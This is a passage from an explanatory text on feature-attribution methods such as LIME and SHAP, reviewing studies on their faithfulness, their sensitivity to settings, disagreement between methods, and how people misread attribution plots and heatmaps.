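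where $x\setminus r$ is the input without those features, and $f(r)$ is the score when only those features remain. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing what mattered ought to lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because what mattered ought to be enough to keep the score up. (The name is confusing, since a *low* value means that the features suffice.)

The two measures can disagree about the same explanation. Take an applicant who meets both of the lender's requirements, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. Compare the strict lender, who demands both income and repayment record, with a lenient one who accepts either:

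| Lender | Features marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (both required) | income | 1 | 1 |
| Strict (both required) | both | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient (either is enough) | income | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient (either is enough) | both | 1 | 0 |

For the strict lender, marking income alone gets the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. For the lenient lender, the scores are reversed. This is why Zhou and colleagues criticise removal tests. When either of two features is enough, whichever one the test removes first will look useless.

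An explanation that marks both features gets a perfect score in every case here, but so would one that marks every feature of any input, since removing them all leaves nothing and keeping them all leaves the input unchanged. Researchers therefore have to limit how many features an explanation can mark, and the limit can affect which method scores best. They also have to decide what removing a feature means, the same difficulty SHAP has with absent features. If a grey rectangle covers part of a photograph, the model's score may drop because of the rectangle itself, not the loss of what it covers.

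One way to test an explanation is to remove the features it marks as important from the whole dataset and train a new model. If accuracy falls, the features were important. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, this measures what the data contain, not what the original model used. If the original model used only income, and the retrained one reaches the same accuracy from the repayment record, we would wrongly conclude that the original did not need income. Comparing explanations with what human experts would have marked doesn't solve the problem either. If a model relies on a watermark, an accurate explanation will mark the watermark, and the experts will disagree with it. Agreement with experts is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

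No single score can settle which method is most faithful, because each score favours certain kinds of approximation. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and the plain gradient, all approximate the model locally and differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Scores also depend on a choice of neighbourhood. A test that removes whole features moves far from the original input, so it favours methods that do the same, while a test that makes tiny changes favours the gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, as one would expect if each evaluation rewards a different kind of approximation.

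A test of an explanation is more useful when it fits the decision the explanation is used for. If a bank wants to tell applicants which single change would help, it can take a sample of past applicants, make the change the explanation suggests for each, and count how often the score improves. That count would measure how often the bank's letters give bad advice, but not how faithful SHAP is in general.

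## Choices made by the person who produces the explanation

To produce an explanation for the lender's letter, the provider chooses a method, a reference input, a way of removing features, a neighbourhood and a number of samples, and then decides which cases to show. Most of the software settings have defaults, so the provider may make a choice without noticing. Each setting can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

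### Method, reference input and removal

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy travelling in second class, it gave a survival probability of 0.96. LIME and SHAP explained that prediction as follows:

| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
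|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

All three signs differ between SHAP and LIME. In the SHAP explanation, the boy's age is the main reason for the high prediction, while in the LIME explanation his age lowers it. The sizes of the two methods' values are not comparable, but most readers would expect the signs to match.

Gosiewska and Biecek suspect an interaction between age and ticket class. They used a third method, Break Down, which adds the features one at a time in a chosen order and records how the average prediction changes. When class comes before age, second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 percentage points and his age then raises them by 81. When age comes first, it raises them by 27 points and second class adds another 48. Second class is a slight disadvantage for male passengers in general, most of whom were adults, but a large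 advantage for a small boy. A method that gives each feature a single number has to combine these two effects, and LIME and SHAP do so differently.

The reference input matters just as much. In the lender example, where $f(a,b)=ab$, the applicant who fails both requirements gets different Shapley values depending on which reference the lender uses:

| Reference | Average score of the reference | Shapley value of each feature |
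|---|---|---|
| An applicant who meets both requirements, (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| An applicant who meets only the income requirement, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants, if 80% meet each requirement | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| All applicants, if 50% meet each requirement | 0.25 | −0.125 |

(The last two rows assume that meeting one requirement is independent of meeting the other.) With (1, 0) as the reference, every mixture of the two people has a poor repayment record and a score of 0, so there is no gap in score to divide. In the last two rows, the size of the attributions depends on who else applied. If the other applicants become weaker, both numbers shrink, even though the model, the applicant and what it would take to get approval stay the same.

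Sarpong and Commey list common references, including an input of all zeros, the population mean, random training cases and, for images, a blurred copy. In many image formats, an input of all zeros is a black picture. With that reference, Integrated Gradients gives all black pixels a score of zero, even if the model relies on those pixels.

The provider also decides how to remove a feature. One option is to replace it with values from the reference cases, regardless of the other features. Another is to average only over cases that share the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. For example, suppose a second lender's model uses only income, so $f(a,b)=a$, and that half of its past applicants met both requirements while the other half met neither. For an applicant who fails both, the first option gives −1/2 to income and 0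 to the repayment record. This matches what the model uses, but the calculation includes people with good incomes and bad repayment records, who do not appear in the data. The second option uses only combinations found in the data, but it gives −1/4 to each feature, even though the model does not use the repayment record.

Removing a feature from an image usually means painting over it, which can itself distort the model's prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a classifier correctly detects a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. These errors are consistently skewed towards "healthy", even when the masks avoid the central area where tumours are most likely. LIME or SHAP can therefore attribute the tumour diagnosis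 to an irrelevant patch just because the blacking out itself changed the prediction.

Sridhar and colleagues call this *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of unmasked inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs it assigns to that class. If the model labels half the original scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. The bias is zero when masking doesn't change the shares. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching from "tumour" to "healthy" and back.

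Earlier remedies fill the masked parts of the input with realistic content, retrain the model on masked inputs or redesign it, all of which can take substantial resources. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked input, they replace it with $Wz+b$, choosing the numbers in $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction matches the model's prediction for the unmasked input. A classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers. Across medical images, texts and tables, this correction consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as the earlier remedies.

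It is less certain that the correction also makes attributions more faithful. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP got better sufficiency scores after the correction, meaning that the features they marked better preserved the original prediction on their own. But the correction is trained to preserve the original prediction on masked inputs, so part of this improvement might come from that training and not from better attributions.

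### Neighbourhood size, number of samples and choice of cases

The provider also sets how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance from the original. For the refused applicant, give the original a weight of 1, each copy with one requirement corrected a weight of $k$, and the copy with both corrected a weight of $k^2$. These weights treat the two requirements as independent, each corrected in a share $k/(1+k)$ of the weighted copies. Correcting income raises the score $ab$ by $b$, and the weighted average of $b$ is that same share. The best-fitting weighted sum therefore has the slope

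$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

for each requirement. At $k=1$ each slope is 0.5, and at $k=0.1$ it is about 0.09. So one provider could tell the applicant that income matters a great deal, and another that it hardly matters, with the same software and the same model.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users how well LIME's simple model fits, but here the apparent fit depends on which measure the provider chooses. When $k$ goes from 1 to 0.1, the weighted mean squared error drops from 0.063 to 0.007, which suggests a much better fit, but $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score that the simple model accounts for, also drops, from 0.67 to 0.17, which suggests a much worse one. The error is small because nearly all the weight is now on the applicant's own case, where there is little room for error.

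The effect also appears in a trained model. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three to sort cases into six groups, and within each group a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. With the default spread of copies, LIME mostly picked the features that sort cases into groups, and in several groups these obscured the features that mattered locally. When they cut the spread to a tenth for one case, LIME found the three local features.

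Both results can be useful, since the first set of features shows why the case belongs to its group and the second shows what matters within that group. Zhang and colleagues knew which features determined the labels in the data, but the forest may have learned something slightly different.

The fewer samples LIME draws, the more its result varies from run to run. If it draws 100 copies of the applicant at random with $k=1$, each slope has a standard error of about 0.05. One run might give 0.55 for income and 0.45 for the repayment record, and the applicant would see a ranking due only to chance. With 10,000 copies, the error falls to about 0.005. Drawing more copies makes the result for a given $k$ more precise but doesn't help in choosing $k$.

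Finally, the provider chooses which cases to show. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell electronics newsgroup messages from cryptography ones, and it was right on 92% of new messages. For one message, LIME picked the same three sensible words, such as "crypto", in all 100 runs. For another, it picked mostly uninformative words. A customer who saw only the first explanation would think the classifier had learned the topic, while one who saw only the second would doubt it. Drawing cases at random before looking at any explanations avoids this problem, but sellers and researchers have an obvious reason to show the clear ones.

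### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because LIME coefficients and SHAP values are on different scales. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

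The researchers turned these habits into six measures and used them to compare LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. On news texts, most pairs of methods agreed on the word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. On the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

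Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features of different explanations on the COMPAS data, but a high overlap there is weak evidence of agreement. The data have only seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three, and two random sets share 71% of their features on average.

A disagreement doesn't always mean that one method is wrong. The conflicts also appeared for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. For example, a score might equal three times income plus savings, and an applicant might have income at the reference value and savings five units above it. The gradient is then 3 for income and 1 for savings, while Integrated Gradients gives 0 to income and 5 to savings. The gradient measures how a further change in each input would affect the score, and Integrated Gradients measures how much each input contributes to the score's gap from the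 reference, so the two rankings should differ. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that methods with similar formulas, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, tended to agree. But someone who reads both rankings as "importance" will see a contradiction.

In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction, chosen because they conflicted, and said which one they would rely on. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7% of those that involved it. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, 32% concerned a better match with intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP, in the participants' view, suit tabular data better.

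Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to do so, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure, comes from these 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best.

### How an honest developer ends up with the expected explanation

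People want explanations partly because a model may do something unlikely. A developer who keeps only the explanations that match intuition is therefore most likely to discard the ones that would have revealed a strange model. One participant rejected an explanation because it seemed unlikely that every feature had counted towards the prediction.

A person can choose a misleading explanation without being dishonest. Suppose a developer expects an image classifier to rely on the animal in a photo, but the first heatmap highlights a watermark. Heatmaps are known to be noisy, so she tries another method, then a different reference image. The third map highlights the animal, and she stops. Each step was defensible, but if the first map had highlighted the animal, she would have accepted it without questioning the method.

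A rough calculation shows the cost. Say that an explanation looks reassuring 90% of the time if the model is sound, and 30% of the time if it relies on a shortcut. One reassuring explanation then favours a sound model by 3 to 1. Now suppose the developer tries up to four settings, stops at the first reassuring result, and the settings err independently. With the flawed model, she finds one with probability

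$$1-0.7^4\approx 0.76$$

With the sound model she nearly always finds one, so the strength of the evidence falls from 3:1 to about 1.3:1. In practice, errors from different settings aren't independent, so the loss is usually smaller, but someone who sees only the final heatmap can't correct for it without knowing how many settings she tried.

### Unequal quality between groups

An explanation method can also work better for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured *fidelity*, how often the simple model behind an explanation makes the same prediction as the complex model. They compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race in four datasets, on income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and re-arrest.

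For LIME explanations of neural networks, fidelity for the worst-served racial group in the bar exam data was 21.4 percentage points below the average. The gap was 6.9 points in the income data and under 1 point in the other two datasets. For logistic regression, the gaps were at most 2 points, presumably because LIME's weighted sums suit it better.

The group that gets less accurate explanations can be the majority. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the worse-served group was only 6.9 points below the average. The average can be that close to the worse-served group's fidelity only if that group makes up about two-thirds of the cases.

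SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. This kind of fidelity doesn't show whether SHAP attributed the prediction to the right features. When the researchers restricted the explanation to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. A provider who shortens the list of features to make it readable may therefore make the explanation less accurate for one group in particular.

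Leaving sex and race out of the data doesn't prevent fidelity gaps between groups, because other features can reveal a person's sex or race. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME with extra weight on the altered copies of the input it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps in three datasets but left differences of 1 to 2 points in some cases. They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy. They took the simulation's assumptions about human behaviour from experiments on a different task, so the harm to applicants is plausible but nobody has observed it.

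### What people trust

A provider who wants to mislead can make a model and its explanations look harmless. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much this can affect trust. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, all of which reproduced at least 97% of its predictions:

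| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race and gender, plus relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation without race, gender or that history | 70% |
| An explanation with that history but without race and gender | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance, but the difference between the first two rows and the last two is too large to be. The students had read a warning that the explanations were only correlational. The explanations were rules for the whole model, not attributions for one case, so the percentages don't carry over directly to LIME or SHAP. All three explanations had high fidelity, but this didn't keep the students from being misled. A provider could mislead people in the same way without bad intent, by leaving out a feature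 because a correlated one makes the explanation shorter.

Another six participants could question the explanation software themselves, for instance about how the model treats different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that recipients benefit from being able to ask for information the provider didn't choose to show.

### Remedies and their limits

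The easiest remedy is to report uncertainty. A provider can run LIME many times and show how much the coefficients vary, which would reveal that 0.55 and 0.45 are indistinguishable. But the resulting interval reflects only what changed between runs. With enough copies, a provider using $k=1$ would report a narrow interval around 0.5, one using $k=0.1$ would report a narrow interval around 0.09, and neither interval would contain the other provider's answer. To show how much the answer depends on the settings, the provider has to vary them too.

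Gosiewska and Biecek propose a different kind of interval, based on how much a feature's contribution changes with the order in which features are added. For the refused applicant, income contributes −1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Showing that range is more helpful than showing −1/2, because it shows that income's contribution depends on the other requirement. More computation won't shrink the range, because it comes from the model. They therefore also suggest reporting interacting features together. For the boy on the Titanic, this would mean reporting one contribution for age and ticket class combined.

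Agreement across methods is another common safeguard, and it is most convincing when the methods work differently. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, but both hide regions and measure how the classifier's score changes, so if the masks themselves push the classifier towards "healthy", both methods will contain the error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but once developers train for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that an explanation is right. Providers can instead choose the explanation with the best faithfulness score, but they still have to choose which score to use. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that there are so many of these metrics that users still don't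 know how to proceed.

Providers can also fix the method, the settings and the rule for selecting cases before they see any results, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. In the calculation above, this would keep the evidence at 3 to 1. Fixing these choices limits selective searching but doesn't correct a bad initial choice. A lender that committed to the reference (1, 0) would still send this applicant two zeros. Testing first on a model with a planted feature, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, could inform the choice. Developers who are exploring a model for faults also need the freedom to try things, so fixed settings make more sense for explanations given to others.

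Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It is based on five choices: what a feature's absence means, what the reference is, which path leads from the reference to the input, which altered copies of the input count as local, and what quantity a method passes back through the layers of a network. Not every method involves all five. Reporting them would let another specialist repeat the calculation and see, for example, that the lender used (1, 1). A careful provider would also report how many settings it tried and how it picked the cases, which the five choices don't cover. The checklist comes from a survey of 105 works, not from an experiment on whether such reports change how people use explanations.

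It is best suited to other researchers. An applicant who is told that her two values of −1/2 are "relative to the reference input (1, 1)" could still easily misread them.

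## What people infer from an explanation

Even when the method is sound and the provider discloses every setting, the recipient has to work out what the numbers or colours imply about the model. People make several recurring mistakes at this step, often confidently.

### Common false inferences

People often assume that a feature that influences a model's prediction also causes the predicted outcome. Suppose the lender's model adds 0.1 to the score of anyone who already holds another bank's credit card, because in past data such people repaid more often. They did so because the other bank had only issued cards to people with sound finances, not because they held the card. An attribution of +0.1 is correct about the model, but an applicant who gets a card to raise her score becomes no more likely to repay. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, showed data scientists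 plots from a model that predicts income. One participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The plots contained nothing about inheritance, so the participant must have supplied that cause.

A second mistake is to treat one case as a general rule. Take the lender that requires both a sufficient income and a clean repayment record. If an applicant with a good income and a bad record is compared with somebody who meets both requirements, her Shapley values are 0 for income and −1 for repayment record. She might well conclude that this lender ignores income. Her brother, who has a low income and a clean record, gets the reverse values. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies had observed people drawing conclusions about a whole model from attributions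 for single cases.

People can also easily mistake a highlighted region for the model's reason. Suppose a heatmap highlights the upper part of a collapsed lung on an X-ray. A doctor notices the collapse there and assumes the model responded to it, but the model may have responded to the tube that another doctor inserted as treatment. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, repeats this objection from the medical literature that a doctor who knows the region still doesn't know what in it the model used.

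People also estimate quantities from how a plot looks. If two plots have different axes, bars of the same length may stand for 0.5 on one and 0.05 on the other. Many participants in Kaur and colleagues' study missed such differences and misjudged how much each feature contributed. One participant who noticed them still struggled to read sizes off a SHAP plot.

### Data scientists reading attribution plots

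One would expect people who build models for a living to avoid these mistakes. Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using a model trained on American census data from 1994. Participants saw plots either from SHAP or from an additive model, which has one curve per feature. All of them had access to a tutorial on the plots. The researchers then asked what the score axis meant. For the local explanations, the answers were as follows:

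| Description of the score axis | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Wrong or missing | 54.6% |

The standard is strict, since somebody can use a plot sensibly without being able to define its axis. But many of those in the last row thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Someone who mistakes the scores for predictions may read a contribution of +0.3 from education as a predicted 30% chance of a high income.

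The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident in the model but no less confident in the explanations, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. One participant, looking at a plot with rearranged names, said that a college education, full-time work in the private sector and a civilian spouse pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". People can tell a sensible story about almost any ranking of familiar features like these, so being able to tell one is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

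Kaur and colleagues had also watched 11 data scientists work with the same tools. The researchers had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predicted income jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 but noticed only 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had built into the task. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

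In the survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and had less confidence in the model. These correlations come from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and some experienced participants accepted rearranged plots without objection.

### How people read highlighted text

A heatmap over text looks harder to misread, because a darker word means a more important one. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read it that way. They told 50 crowdworkers that a model was judging whether a text was positive or negative. Each person saw 150 short sentences with the words shaded in red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shades were random, and participants had no other information about the model. If they went by the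 shading alone, word length should not have affected their ratings.

Shade had by far the largest effect on people's ratings. But among words with the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have more colour behind them. If "bad" and "terrible" have the same score, they get the same shade, but the box behind "terrible" is nearly three times as wide.

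Several other factors unrelated to the model also changed the ratings. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because people compared each shade with more neighbours. Ratings rose gradually over the session. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that participants mixed in their own view of what matters in a review. One person gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important, but a user would need to know if a model relied on punctuation.

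Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 English speakers and real Integrated Gradients scores instead of random ones. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study, so that effect is less certain.

The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowdworkers to rate words in Wikipedia sentences, and again found the effect of word length, with both random shades and SHAP values. With random shades, a darker "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. A darker neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. Both effects appeared again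 with SHAP values, but within a phrase they came from the word on the right. The details are unsettled, and Jacovi and colleagues claim only to have proved that such effects exist. Still, most people probably don't read an explanation one word at a time, as the method computes it.

### The feeling of having understood

People tend to think they understand things far better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until a child asks them to explain it. Xuan and colleagues looked for a similar illusion in people who read explanations of AI models.

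The study used two interpretable models, logistic regression and decision trees, so that every explanation was faithful and any false belief had to come from the reader. Its 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model, a plot of its decisions across the input space, a counterfactual, and a chart of feature importance. For each one, participants judged one statement about what the explanation showed and another about what it left open. A counterfactual, for instance, might show that an applicant would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income. It leaves open whether income was the most important feature, but a reader can easily infer that it was.

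For all four kinds of explanation, people were better at recognising what the explanation showed than what it left open. They understood the importance charts and decision plots best, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. People who correctly identified what an explanation showed were more confident than those who did not, but people who recognised what it left open were less confident than those who drew a conclusion it didn't support. A provider who picks the explanation that users find easiest may therefore also pick the one they misread most confidently.

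### Predicting the model's output

Researchers can ask people to predict a model's output instead of asking whether they understand the model. This is called *forward simulation*. It is an incomplete test of understanding, but someone who can't predict a simple model better than chance hasn't learned much about it.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test how much an explanation's accuracy matters to its reader. Their 200 participants saw curves of 200 time points. Each curve was a random wiggle with either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, added somewhere along it. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell which one had been added. A heatmap over the curve marked its location.

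The researchers made the heatmap less correct by sliding the highlight sideways. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the curve that decided the class, depending on which of the four groups a participant was in. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described in their own words the pattern the AI used.

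| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

If everyone in a group guesses on all 20 curves, their scores should average 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/20}\approx 0.11$, or 11 points. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups are close to that. Yet at 70% the highlight still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so useful information remained. The study had no group without a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the displaced highlight gave too little help or drew people's attention to the wrong place.

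The experiment doesn't establish whether small errors are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 85% and 100% groups runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, because accuracy was significantly lower in the 70% group and hardly changed below that. But accuracy may have levelled off because people in the 70% group were only 4.4 points above chance and had little left to lose. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which fits a steady decline just as well.

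A fully correct heatmap did not guarantee understanding either. In that group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance, so few scored close to the average of 69%. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. When asked about the AI's pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the colours, saying for example that the AI concentrated on the hot areas.

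Some participants predicted well without describing the right rule. Of the 23 who reached 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a different one and two reported none. Luck can't explain the scores of the 11 who didn't describe the right pattern. A person who guesses has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20, so a group of 51 guessers would contain even one such score less than a third of the time. These 11 had probably learned to associate a highlighted shape with a class but couldn't put it into words, or had learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. Conversely, in the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly.

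Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to who had understood. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although nobody in either group got more than 75% of the curves right. Ratings on five statements about the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the fully correct group. In the 85% group, most of these correlations were nearly zero, even though some people still predicted well. Within the fully correct group, ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored at least 80%. That comparison rests on about 25 people on each side, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on satisfaction surveys, because the ratings were least informative about the people who had failed to understand.

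### Faithfulness scores and understanding

Julien Colin and others had reached a different result in 2022. As Baer and colleagues describe that study, participants saw saliency maps for images along with the AI's output, then used the maps to predict its output for new images. Across several image tasks, the study found no clear link between a method's faithfulness score and how well people predicted. On some datasets, people did worse with the methods that scored higher.

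Differences in study design could explain this. Colin and others compared existing explanation methods, whose maps also differ in appearance, complexity and how much they highlight. A more faithful map can be harder to read, which would hide or reverse its advantage. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight. In an image task, people can also use what they know about the objects in the picture, which they couldn't do with the random curves. Colin and others also had to rely on computed faithfulness scores, while Baer and colleagues set the correctness themselves.

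The methods in such comparisons also tend to have similar faithfulness scores. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, a 30-point difference in correctness produced a 14.6-point difference in accuracy, or about half a point of accuracy per point of correctness. If that rate held elsewhere, two methods 10 points apart would differ by about 5 points in accuracy, which is less than the 8.6-point difference that Baer and colleagues chose groups of 50 to detect. The two scales aren't really comparable, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the two studies need not conflict. Large errors in an explanation can make it useless to the reader, while the differences between established methods may matter less than how easy their output is to read.

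### Corrected displays, instruction and practice

A better display can remove some misreadings. Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars of a fixed maximum height, drawn apart from the text, and the effect of word length vanished. They also tried correcting the shading, using ratings from their first study to lighten the words they estimated people would overrate and darken those they would underrate. This removed the upward drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither display removed most of the other biases, and readers of the bar charts could still substitute their own opinion of what matters.

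Instruction has a weaker record. Most of Kaur and colleagues' participants could not say what the scores meant, even after a tutorial that explained them. The study had no comparison group without the tutorial, so we can't tell whether it helped a little or not at all. Practice with feedback worked better, at least when the explanations were correct. In Baer and colleagues' study, the group given fully correct explanations had an average accuracy clearly above chance by the seventh practice curve, but the other groups' average never clearly rose above chance during practice. Practice also requires many cases and the model's answer to each, which a developer can arrange but an applicant with one refusal letter cannot.

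Another option is to give people a different kind of explanation. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, participants read the plots of the additive model more accurately than SHAP plots, with more confidence and less mental effort. Galinkin reports an experiment by Arora and others in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to human readers. The weights of a simple linear model that imitated the language model helped them do this, but LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. Perhaps the weights helped because they showed which words mattered in general, not only in one review.

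Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. The lender's letter could do this with one sentence under the two values of −1/2: "Correcting only one of these problems would not change the decision." The applicant could act on that sentence without understanding Shapley values.

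## Using explanations to find faults in a model

Unlike the refused applicant, developers can run the model as often as they like and check whatever an explanation suggests. The fault they usually look for with attributions is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, an engineer receives a network that is supposed to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Such a network can do well on test images from the same source but fail at another hospital.

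The search for a shortcut usually goes like this:

| Step | What the engineer does | Does it need an attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Looks at heatmaps for a sample of X-rays | Yes |
| Suspect | Notices the tag and judges that it has no medical meaning | No, the idea can come from elsewhere |
| Intervene | Adds or removes the tag and measures how the output changes | No |
| Correct | Cleans the data and retrains, or applies a correction method | Only for some methods |
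| Retest | Tries the new model on X-rays from other hospitals | No |

Adebayo and colleagues express the intervention as a single number. Let $x$ be an image without the tag, $x+c$ the same image with the tag pasted in, $\hat y$ the class the model predicts, and $j$ the class that the tag accompanied in the training data. Then

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl[\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

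If the engineer pastes the tag into 200 X-rays that the network called healthy, and 180 predictions change to "arthritis", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as relying on the shortcut if it scores above 0.85 and as free of it if it scores below 0.1. The engineer can therefore test for the shortcut without a heatmap, but only after thinking of the tag. So the case for attributions depends mostly on whether they lead people to suspect the right shortcut.

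### The cases behind the claim

The best-known demonstration comes from the original LIME article. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME explanations:

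| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

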